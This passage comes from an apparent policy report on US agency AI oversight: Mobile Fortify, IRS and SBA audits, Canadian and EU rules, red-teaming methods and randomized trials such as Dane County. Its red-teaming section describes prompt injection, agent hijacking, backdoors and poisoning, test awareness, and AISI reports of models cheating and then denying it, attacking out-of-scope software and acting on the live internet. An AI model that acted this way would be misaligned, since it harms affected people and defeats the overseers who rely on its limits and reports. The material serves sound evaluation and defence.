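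The disagreement depends on whether officials review the material independently. If software ranks 500 applications and an official reads only the top 20, the software has in effect rejected the other 480. OPM's reasoning would hold for the 20 applications the official read but not for the rest. M-25-21 calls for an agency to justify withholding the label, but not for evidence of how officials use the output. A narrow category would be easier to defend if agencies had to provide that evidence.

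### Mobile Fortify

Immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they encounter. Homeland Security labels the app high-impact, so the memo's safeguards apply to it. According to the department's *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025, an officer photographs a face or an identity document, or captures fingerprints with the phone's camera. The app sends the data to Customs and Border Protection, which runs it through government matching systems and returns possible matches with biographical details.

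According to the ICE entry, the agency began using the app on May 20, 2025, and the app handles personal information and has a security authorization. The entry also lists what the app produces and identifies the technology company NEC as CBP's supplier. ICE did not train, test or evaluate the underlying models, according to the entry, because CBP owns and operates them.

The entry describes almost every safeguard as unfinished, eight months after officers began using the app:

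- ICE had not completed pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment or the independent review. It planned to identify the app's potential impacts during the assessment.
- It was still developing monitoring protocols. The field for operator training repeats that answer, so readers cannot tell whether officers had received any training.
- It was still working on a fail-safe, an appeal process and a way for users to give feedback.

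CBP's own entry, by contrast, described the monitoring protocols as sufficient, according to Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn't Do What DHS Says It*, which quotes reporting by WIRED. Both answers could be accurate if CBP monitors the matching software while nobody yet monitors what ICE officers do with the results. Testing could have the same gap, because CBP can measure how well the models compare faces, but ICE officers decide whom to photograph, under what conditions, and what to do about a match.

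The size of the database makes error rates especially important. According to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), the app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. If the software wrongly matched two different people once in every 10 million comparisons, a search of 1.2 billion images would return about 120 false matches on average. The real figure could be much lower if each search covers only part of the database or the software is more accurate. ICE's entry gives neither an error rate nor the number of images in a typical search.

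The privacy documents have similar gaps. Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight* describes a privacy threshold analysis for the app. This is an initial review to decide whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment. Techdirt reported that neither agency had published a full assessment. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Report Questions ICE Data Collection Practices*, a 2026 report by Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, found that the department was relying on earlier privacy work that had little bearing on how officers now use the app.

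An appeal process matters because a false match could lead to detention. A coalition letter from EPIC (2025), a privacy group, cites the department's most recent known policy, which bars face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement. The letter alleges that ICE was treating the app's result as a definitive determination of immigration status. If so, officers were violating the policy. But the policy would still allow officers to give a match decisive weight if they also had some other evidence.

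The memo required an impact assessment before deployment but gave agencies a year to document their compliance. ICE introduced Mobile Fortify during that year, so the timing was open to some dispute until April 3, 2026. After that date, ICE had to complete the safeguards, obtain a waiver or stop using the app. FedScoop reported that the app was still in use after the deadline, when the department had not updated its inventory. FedScoop's account of the July update does not mention the app.

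### The tax and small-business audits

Inspectors can ask for documents that an inventory does not contain. In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which independently audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reported on five deployed high-impact systems that help the agency choose which tax returns to examine. Two of them had no documented impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). The IRS had assessed the other three, but under guidance older than M-25-21, which sets the current rules.

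The inspectors also asked how the IRS knew that the data was good enough. Only one of the five systems had any testing documentation. Staff said they had checked the data for all five, and managers acknowledged that they had not made written procedures a priority, as FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports. The systems take their data from a central warehouse whose web page warns users not to rely on it in place of the original sources for operational decisions. This warning makes the missing records more serious, though it doesn't show that the data was wrong.

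The IRS agreed to complete the assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. The inspector general made two recommendations, on impact assessments and data quality, but did not recommend switching the systems off in the meantime. The IRS had adopted its own AI policy in February, but officials said that by July the Treasury had still not given them guidance on implementing the memo.

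The public would have had little chance of finding these problems without inspectors. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) found that the IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025. The agency left 65 out of public reporting because they were too sensitive or were exempt research.

The Small Business Administration audit, also from September 2026, found a failure at an earlier stage. The agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses, had not convened its AI governance board and had not finished its AI strategy, according to Bracken. The inspector general had good grounds to call the disputed Palantir fraud pilot high-impact, because the model could flag loans as fraudulent and M-25-21's list includes detecting fraudulent use of government services. The agency might still have claimed the exemption for pilots, but the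 chief AI officer must certify and track exempt pilots, and this one was not in the inventory. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

### What an audit of documents can show

Auditors can use an agency's documents to establish whether it followed its own process. A dated, signed impact assessment shows whether the agency wrote it before or after deployment and who accepted the risk. Test records allow someone else to repeat the test. When they are missing, as they were for four of the five IRS systems, nobody can confirm what staff say they checked.

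But complete or missing paperwork alone cannot show how well a system works, such as how accurately a model selects tax returns. The IRS audit does not show that any taxpayer faced an unjustified examination, and its sample of five is too small to estimate how common the gaps are across the agency, let alone the government.

An auditor needs cases with known outcomes to measure a system's performance. For the IRS models, examiners could review a random sample of returns without knowing which ones the software had picked, then compare how often errors appeared in those returns and in the rest. Errors in the rest would show what the software missed. The review could also show whether the software wrongly picks some groups of taxpayers more often than others.

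Testing the system would cost far more than checking a file, and it would require access to confidential tax data. A document audit is still a sensible first step because it is cheap and can identify the systems that most need testing. Agencies and the public should not treat a clean document audit as evidence that the system is accurate.

### Graded duties in Canada and legal duties in the EU

Canada avoids some of the dispute over "principal basis" by grading each system by its impact. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that assists an official's judgment as well as software that replaces it. Before using such a system, a federal department answers a long questionnaire about the decision, the people it affects, the data and the algorithm. The score puts the system at one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact.

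The duties increase with the level. At the lowest level, software can make decisions without direct human involvement. From level II, the department must have an independent expert review the system. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. A level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration.

In Canada, a tool that only sorts applications can therefore be subject to some duties but not the strictest ones. Canada's immigration department, for example, published an assessment of software that sorts visitor visa applications. A US agency could argue that similar software is not a principal basis for any decision, so none of M-25-21's safeguards apply. Canadian departments still score their own systems, which gives them a reason to choose favorable answers, but they must publish the results,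 so outsiders can at least challenge them.

The EU's AI Act will make these duties law. Public authorities that use high-risk AI will have to assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Before first using most such systems, they will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights and notify a national regulator of the results. A system on the Act's high-risk list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions, unless it profiles people. "Materially influencing" is a lower threshold than "principal basis," so it should cover more of the tools that US agencies describe as supportive.

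None of this has been tested in practice. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them until December 2, 2027. For systems already on the market before the duties began and intended for public authorities, the original Act set a deadline of August 2030.

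## Adversarial testing: attacking the system before others do

M-25-21 requires agencies to test how a system performs in the use they expect. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers look for failures and misuse that agencies did not plan for.

### One exercise from start to finish

A hypothetical agency that pays disability benefits receives a million claims a year. It wants an assistant that runs on a commercial language model. The assistant reads each claim file, including letters and medical reports that claimants upload, summarizes it for a caseworker and places the claim in one of three queues: urgent, standard or suspected fraud. It can also search other claim files.

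The testers first decide what to attack. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that most AI red teams focus on the model and neglect the software, data and people around it. For this assistant, the test should include the upload page, the search function, the account permissions and the caseworkers who read the summaries. A model that resists every attack in the supplier's laboratory can still harm claimants if the agency lets it search files it doesn't need.

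Next, the testers list who or what could cause harm. A claimant, or someone paid to help with claims, could plant an instruction in a medical report, hoping the model will obey it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking when the model can take actions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, explains in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that the weakness arises because developers generally build these systems to give the model their trusted instructions and the untrusted document as a single input.

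Officials could misuse the tool too. A caseworker might look up a former partner, or a manager might ask for reasons to refuse claims from one nationality. The tool can also fail without an attacker, for example because of a faint scan or a file that mixes two people's records. A supplier or insider could also have altered the model so that it behaves differently when a certain detail appears.

The agency should define failure before testing starts, because otherwise managers can explain away each bad result afterward. A plan for the four threats might look like this:

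| Threat | Test case | What counts as a failure | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | A medical report that contains an instruction about the queue | The claim changes queue, or the summary omits evidence | A caseworker confirms every referral for fraud |
| Misuse by officials | A caseworker's account asks for a file unrelated to its cases | The assistant returns the file, or the log has no record of the request | The search covers only assigned claims |
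| Unusual inputs | A faint scan, or two people's records in one file | The summary states something the file does not support | Unreadable pages go to a person |
| Hidden behavior | Matched files that differ only in the clinic or the date | The queue depends on a detail that should not matter | The agency withdraws that version and traces who changed it |

The agency should also rank failures by severity, because a wrong fraud referral could stop someone's income, while a clumsy summary wastes a caseworker's time. It might decide to delay the launch if testing produces even one unexplained fraud referral.

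Designing good test cases takes people who know the work and people who know how models fail. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes an event that seated at least one clinician and one computer scientist at each table. The clinicians contributed realistic and ethically difficult situations, and the technical participants knew how to probe the model's limits. The organizers supplied prepared clinical notes so that participants didn't have to invent a patient record for every question. The benefits agency could do the same with a few dozen fictional claim files, each in a clean version and an altered one. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, testers should run each version several times before attributing a changed result to the alteration.

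Testers need to score both whether the system did something harmful and whether its user could have noticed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that scored both. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the AI agent had taken the harmful action, and a second judge rated the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack. An agency that automates its scoring this way should have people rescore a sample, because the judge can be wrong.

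Testers should also check how the system reached its answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. The benefits assistant should not pass if it picks the right queue only because someone left the old decision in the test file.

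When a system fails a test, the quickest fix is usually to add an instruction telling the model not to repeat the mistake, but this may stop only the attack the testers used. Limits outside the model are more dependable because they work even when an attack on the model succeeds. A NIST notice in the Federal Register (2026) gives the example of "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. An assistant that can't open other people's files can't disclose them, even if a planted instruction tells it to.

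The testers then repeat the failed cases and try new versions of the attack that take the fix into account. They also rerun ordinary claims, because a fix can make the assistant refuse too much. For example, it might decline to summarize any report that contains the word "instruction". Majumdar and colleagues consider red teaming performative if an organization does not track the findings and verify the fixes. Keeping some test cases from the developers also helps prevent them from tuning the system to pass those cases.

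### How much a clean result shows

Suppose the agency also runs the assistant on 300 claims and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 trials. Across a million claims, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

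This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and representative. An agency that tests three hundred rewordings of the same letter learns little more than it would from testing one. If all three hundred files are clean and typed, the results are weak evidence about handwritten ones.

Small failure rates matter more when an attacker can keep trying. If an attack works 1% of the time, the probability that it works at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Someone who files hundreds of false claims will probably get at least one through, even though each claim has only a 1% chance.

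CAISI measured the effect of repeated attempts with five attack tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attack had an independent 57% chance each time, 25 attempts would almost certainly have produced a success, so some attacks must have kept failing while others worked almost every time. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately as well as at the average, which would show an agency whether its system is vulnerable to sending the harmless email or to stealing files.

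### Why a red team's success rate is not the failure rate

Red teamers look for the cases most likely to fail and keep changing their attacks until something works, so breaking the benefits assistant in 40 of 100 attempts does not mean that it mishandles 40% of claims. The harm also depends on how often people attack. If one claim in 10,000 contained a planted instruction and 40% of those instructions worked, a million claims would include 40 successful attacks. An ordinary reading error in 1% of claims would affect 10,000, and a red team that tested only planted instructions would miss those errors. Each successful attack could still do more damage than a reading error, because the attacker chooses the target.

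The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe shows how much a success rate depends on the rules. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models from 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which made attacks easier than they usually are in real life. But experiments that participants never submitted for judging were counted as failed attempts, which lowered the rate. Dziemian and colleagues caution that the rates do not measure security in real deployment.

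The comparison between models is more useful because participants attacked all of them under similar rules. They successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the final results, but Opus 4.5 in only 13. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests such comparisons can help users choose a model.

The competition's results can also help an agency choose which attacks to reuse in its own tests. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. An agency that tests with attacks collected from weak models could therefore conclude that a stronger model is safe when nobody has seriously attacked it.

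### Looking for hidden behavior

Random testing is a poor way to find behavior that someone has deliberately hidden. A backdoor is a hidden response that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears in the input. *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) notes that backdoors in language models can be effective and stealthy, and that some need only a specific sentence structure to activate. If the trigger appears in one document in a million, a random sample of 300 documents has about a 0.03% chance of including it.

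An attacker could introduce the behavior by tampering with the training data, which researchers call poisoning. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* lists poisoning as one of three major security problems for AI agents, although the institute wants agencies to adopt agents faster. A supplier's employee or a contractor who adapts the model for the agency could also alter it. Majumdar and colleagues point out that most AI experts fail to consider insiders.

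Testers can find hidden triggers more easily by considering what an attacker would want. Someone who wanted certain claims approved would need a trigger that those claims could contain, such as the name of a clinic or an unusual phrase in a letter. Testers can vary such details across otherwise identical files and look for unexplained changes in the system's decisions, though this covers only the triggers they think of.

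The agency can also test its red team by having a trusted employee plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model for the team to find, without telling them what it is. If the team misses it, their failure to find a backdoor in the real model is little evidence that none exists. If they find it, the agency has somewhat more reason to trust their results, though a malicious insider may hide a backdoor more carefully.

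Because testing is weak here, much of the protection has to come from controlling who can change the model. The agency can require two people to approve each change and check that the installed version is the approved one. But if the model runs on the supplier's computers, the agency has to trust the supplier about which version is running. The agency can still limit the damage by restricting what the assistant can do without a caseworker.

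### What governments have tried

The Pentagon tested language models with the people who might use them. Its Chief Digital and AI Office worked with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes AI evaluations, to test two possible uses in military medicine, summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions. More than 200 volunteer clinicians and health analysts tried three well-known models on fictional cases and produced over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025). OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reports that the office had offered money for findings in a similar exercise in spring 2024.

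The 800 findings show that clinicians can find many problems in a short exercise, but the models' failure rate is unknown because the Pentagon did not disclose the number of attempts. It mentioned demographic bias but gave few other details, and it withheld the models' names. Hiding the names from participants during the test was sensible, since a model's reputation could have influenced them, but because the Pentagon also withheld the names afterward, other hospital systems cannot tell whether the findings apply to their own software. The office planned to turn the results into test datasets for future suppliers and to write a guide so that other parts of the military could run similar exercises.

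CAISI's hijacking tests had a narrower design and produced more informative numbers. Its staff used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated offices, banks, travel services and chat systems in which an AI agent performs ordinary tasks while encountering planted instructions. They tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, and the strongest known attack succeeded only 11% of the time. Working with testers from AISI, they then developed new attacks against that model on one random set of tasks and measured the attacks' success on another. The best one succeeded 81% of the time.

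The attack also worked on a separate set of tasks, so it had not merely been tuned to the examples its designers used. The new attacks worked in the other three simulated settings too. If CAISI had tested only the known attacks, it would have reported that the system was fairly secure. The model is long out of date, so the 81% figure doesn't apply to what agencies can buy now, but the method is still useful.

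Governments have also opened testing to the public. In fall 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence enrolled 457 US residents to attack three language models. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any adult resident could enroll. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant make factual errors, and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organizers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for an in-person exercise at a cybersecurity conference, where participants attacked office software from four suppliers. In Singapore, a government agency ran a similar challenge on bias across nine countries and languages.

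Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom helped run these exercises, argue that a broad public can notice harms that a supplier's staff would overlook. This is plausible, especially for languages the staff don't speak. But their short paper gives no failure rates, and a film guide that reveals an ending is very different from a tool that stops someone's benefits. People who have claimed benefits would be more useful testers for the invented assistant than a random sample of the public.

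### The UK institute's 2026 tests

AISI mostly tests the models themselves, before agencies or companies build anything on them. One of its main goals is to measure how well a model could attack computer networks. Its standard suite contains 95 narrow cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert-level ones, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also completed a simulated 32-step intrusion in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

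In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder simulated company network in which the designers had planted no route to the goal. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while an older model never succeeded. With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is at least 78%. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, 300 runs would cost roughly $50,000 to $130,000, which may be one reason such tests include so few runs.

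The result does not show that these models could break into a real agency. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and no human defenders watched the network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But the test is relevant to agencies that hold sensitive files. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

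AISI also tests whether models stay within their instructions. In simulations before the release of GPT-6 Astra, it gave models a security task and checked whether they attacked software outside the permitted scope. The simulated targets included open-source projects, where tampering could affect everyone who uses the code. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as approval. The model still occasionally attacked when AISI stated the permitted scope more clearly.

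This result gives an agency a reason to test what an agent does when its instructions are vague and nobody is available to answer its questions. The 29.2% figure is not a forecast for the public version, because AISI had turned off OpenAI's standard safeguards, which are meant to block these attacks. The test also doesn't show how the benefits assistant would behave, because that assistant has different tools and tasks.

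Testing can itself cause harm. AISI reported that in July 2026 it ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 runs in all, and gave them internet access. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 cases, some of them against real people and organizations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that 10 runs were affected. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm.

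AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most work around the start of October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An agency testing a benefits assistant should likewise use a copy that cannot send letters or change payments.

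### When a model recognizes the test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is in a test. AISI named this as the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra simulations. A model might behave better because it expects someone to grade it, or attack more freely because it has concluded that the targets are not real.

Three hundred clean trials are weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use if it could tell that all 300 were tests. OpenAI's report on its own safety tests, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The problem also seems to be growing. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi, OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Zvi infers that future versions will always be aware of being tested unless OpenAI changes course,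 but the finding alone does not show this.

Testers can make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. An agency has an advantage here because it can base test cases on real files, with their odd formatting, missing pages and contradictory dates, after removing personal details. It can also run the same case with and without an obvious sign that it is a test. If the results differ, the agency's other test results are doubtful. Matching results don't prove that the others are reliable, because the model may have recognized both versions as tests.

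Test awareness should matter less for some threats than for others. Detecting a test cannot make a model read a faint scan more accurately. The concern is greatest for behavior that the model could suppress during a test, such as going beyond its instructions.

### Results that go out of date

A supplier can replace the model behind a tool overnight, and the new version may be weaker in some respect even if it is more capable overall. While preparing the GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI observed that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Zvi reports that OpenAI then adjusted the models' refusals, which partly solved the problem. An agency that had tested GPT-6 Astra could not have assumed that its results still applied to GPT-6.2.

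The tests also become outdated. AISI spent five months designing Zero Energy, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, but models solved it much sooner than AISI had expected. Known attacks reveal less once suppliers have trained their models against them, as CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% showed.

An agency can require its supplier to keep the tested version available and give notice before changing it. The agency can then rerun a standard set of cases automatically for every update and bring back human testers for larger changes. But an agency that waits for new tests may keep using an old version with a known security flaw, so it needs to install urgent security fixes first and test the system afterward.

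### Testers who depend on the agency or supplier

A red team needs access, and whoever grants it can influence what the team finds. The UK's AISI gets early access to models under voluntary agreements with developers. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes earlier reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In September, AISI said that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The UK's AI minister has since said AISI is testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all.

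An agency's own red team has its own conflict of interest if it reports to the manager who wants to launch the tool. Hiring outsiders helps only if they can publish their findings, or at least report to someone other than that manager. Suppliers can also be useful partners. AI companies helped sponsor the hijacking competition and received data on attacks against their own models, which they could use to fix them. But some of their employees coauthored the paper about the competition.

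The best time for an agency to demand access is before it signs a contract, when the supplier still wants the sale. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon lead its own tests at that stage instead of relying on suppliers, with its AI Rapid Capabilities Cell doing the red teaming. But the Pentagon set up that office to speed up AI adoption, so the testers would be free of the supplier's influence but would still work for an organization with a reason to approve the product.

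### The safety-engineering critique

Some safety engineers object that the AI industry uses "red teaming" loosely, in place of established methods. Khlaaf and Myers West make this case for military systems in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. In their account, safety engineering starts with deciding how much risk society will accept from a particular system in a particular setting. Engineers then verify that the system meets its safety requirements and validate that it does its job in the real environment. A safety case sets out the argument and evidence that the risk is acceptably low.

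Some argue that AI red teaming usually means probing a general-purpose model for harmful outputs and then adjusting its safeguards. Without a defined setting or an accepted level of risk, testers have nothing to measure the results against. In the term's older cybersecurity meaning, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organization can detect it and respond, which many AI exercises never test.

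The numbers support part of this critique. Khlaaf and Myers West cite safety integrity levels, which engineers use to rate protective functions such as an emergency shutdown. A level 1 function may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and a level 4 function 0.001% to 0.01%. Three hundred trials without a failure can support a claim of about a 1% failure rate, the boundary between levels 1 and 2. Even the most lenient level 4 claim would need about 30,000 such trials. A red team's handpicked attacks would not count toward either total because they are not a representative sample.

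Majumdar and colleagues accept much of this but would keep red teaming as one part of a wider testing program, alongside standard tests and continued monitoring. That seems the better conclusion, because engineers can verify only written requirements, and red teamers can find failures that those requirements miss. For example, a specification for the benefits assistant might require accurate summaries without mentioning that a claimant could address instructions to the model.

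Integrity levels are also hard to apply to a language model. An emergency shutdown either works or doesn't, whereas a summary can be mostly right and still leave out the one sentence that mattered. The agency can avoid some of this difficulty by stating narrower requirements, such as "The assistant never moves a claim to the fraud queue without a caseworker's approval." Ordinary software can enforce that rule, and engineers can verify it, however the model behaves. Neither a red team nor a software check can establish whether caseworkers would give that approval too readily unless someone also watches them work.

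## Trials that compare decisions made with and without AI

An agency can find out whether caseworkers approve an AI tool's fraud referrals too readily by comparing their decisions with those of similar caseworkers who work without the tool. Most pilots don't include this comparison. Agencies give the tool to some staff, ask whether they like it and decide whether to buy more. OMB memo M-25-21 does not require pilots to have a comparison group.

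### What turns a pilot into an experiment

Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency introduces its assistant and wrong decisions fall from 10% to 8%. The assistant may have caused the drop, but new training, a simpler form or an easier batch of claims could also explain it. A comparison group of similar claims, decided in the same months without the assistant, would show how far errors would have fallen anyway.

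The agency also has to choose its main outcome before the trial starts. If it measures 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, on average one will appear to change even if the tool does nothing, and managers will be tempted to announce that one. A good main outcome here would be the share of decisions that an expert reviewer finds wrong, as long as the reviewer doesn't know which claims involved the assistant.

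The plan needs a sample size and a rule for stopping. An agency that checks its results five times during the trial, and stops at the first significant difference, has about a 14% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist, instead of 5%. It still needs to stop early if the tool is hurting people, so the plan should set a stricter threshold for early checks and give the decision to someone outside the project. The agency should also commit to publishing the result whatever it is, so that other agencies don't hear only about the successes.

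### Random assignment, staggered introduction and silent running

A randomized trial assigns cases at random to be decided with or without AI advice. This tends to balance the two groups, even on factors that nobody recorded, such as how persuasive a claimant was. An official makes the final decision in both groups, so an agency can use this design even where the law forbids automated decisions. However, officials who handle both kinds of case may learn patterns in the tool's advice and apply them to cases without it, which makes the tool's effect look smaller than it is.

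In a staggered introduction, offices receive the tool on different dates, preferably in random order, and analysts compare the offices that have it with those still waiting. This design suits tools that require a whole office to retrain, but cases within an office tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information. Offices also tend to change several things at once. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted a new bail score in 2014 along with related policy changes, and MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* first measured their combined effect. A supplementary report later examined the role of risk-based decisions.

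In silent running, the software produces advice on real cases, and the agency stores it without showing it to the officials who decide. This is a sensible first step because the advice can't change anyone's decision. Reviewers can see how often the software and the officials disagree, and then study those cases. But they can't learn from silent running whether officials would follow bad advice or ignore good advice. The Los Angeles court's tests on motions that judges have already decided have the same limit.

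### How many cases a trial needs

Assume that the benefits agency wants to detect a fall in wrong decisions from 10% to 8%. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The standard formula for the number of cases in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

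The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.10 and *p*₂ = 0.08, *n* is about 3,200, so the two groups together need about 6,400 claims. An agency that receives a million claims a year gets that many in under three days. Checking the decisions takes longer. At half an hour per file, the reviewers would need 3,200 hours, roughly a year's work for two people.

Rare errors are much harder to study. Suppose the agency wrongly cuts off someone's only income in one of every 1,000 claims, and the assistant doubles that rate. A trial with 3,200 claims in each group would produce about three such errors without the assistant and six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting the doubling with 80% power would take about 23,500 claims in each group. Detecting a one-fifth reduction in the original error rate would take about 350,000 in each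 group.

A trial of ordinary size can show that a tool reduces common mistakes but fail to detect an increase in the worst ones. The agency should investigate each grave error during the trial, without waiting for a statistically significant difference, and keep monitoring after the trial ends.

### The Dane County trial

Researchers at Harvard and other universities ran what they describe as the first real-world randomized trial of how a pretrial risk score affects judges' decisions. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest there, a court commissioner, whom the papers call a judge, decides whether the person can go free on a signed promise to return (a signature bond) or must first deposit cash bail.

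The score is the Public Safety Assessment, a fixed formula that is much simpler than the AI systems in earlier sections. It weights nine factors covering age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates a defendant's risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags defendants with a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these ratings with local policy and recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

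In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the printout to the judge only if the case number was even, so the odd-numbered cases amounted to silent running. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or record. In even-numbered cases the judge also saw the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history used to produce them.

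The early analyses cover 1,891 people, counting only each person's first arrest in the study. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, also compared the judge's decisions with the formula's recommendations. The counts in the two papers give these results:

| Share of all cases in the group | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
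|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |

The score changed who had to post cash bail but hardly changed how many people did. Imai and colleagues saw hints that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. They are right to call this evidence suggestive, because analyses of many subgroups often turn up patterns by chance.

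The sample was also too small to show much about violent crime. There were 49 cases of new violent crime without the score and 60 with it. With groups this size, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the score cut violent crime roughly in half.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which cover cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and a two-year follow-up. Seeing the score again moved the commissioner's decisions toward its recommendations. Among people rated 5 for the risk of a new crime, 55% had to post cash bail when the commissioner saw the score and 42% when he or she did not. But there was a new crime in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, a difference that chance can explain. The researchers also found no significant change in violent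 crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

The county hoped for less crime, fewer missed hearings and less time in jail, but the trial found none of these improvements. The trial would have been a success if the county had chosen commissioners' use of the score as its outcome.

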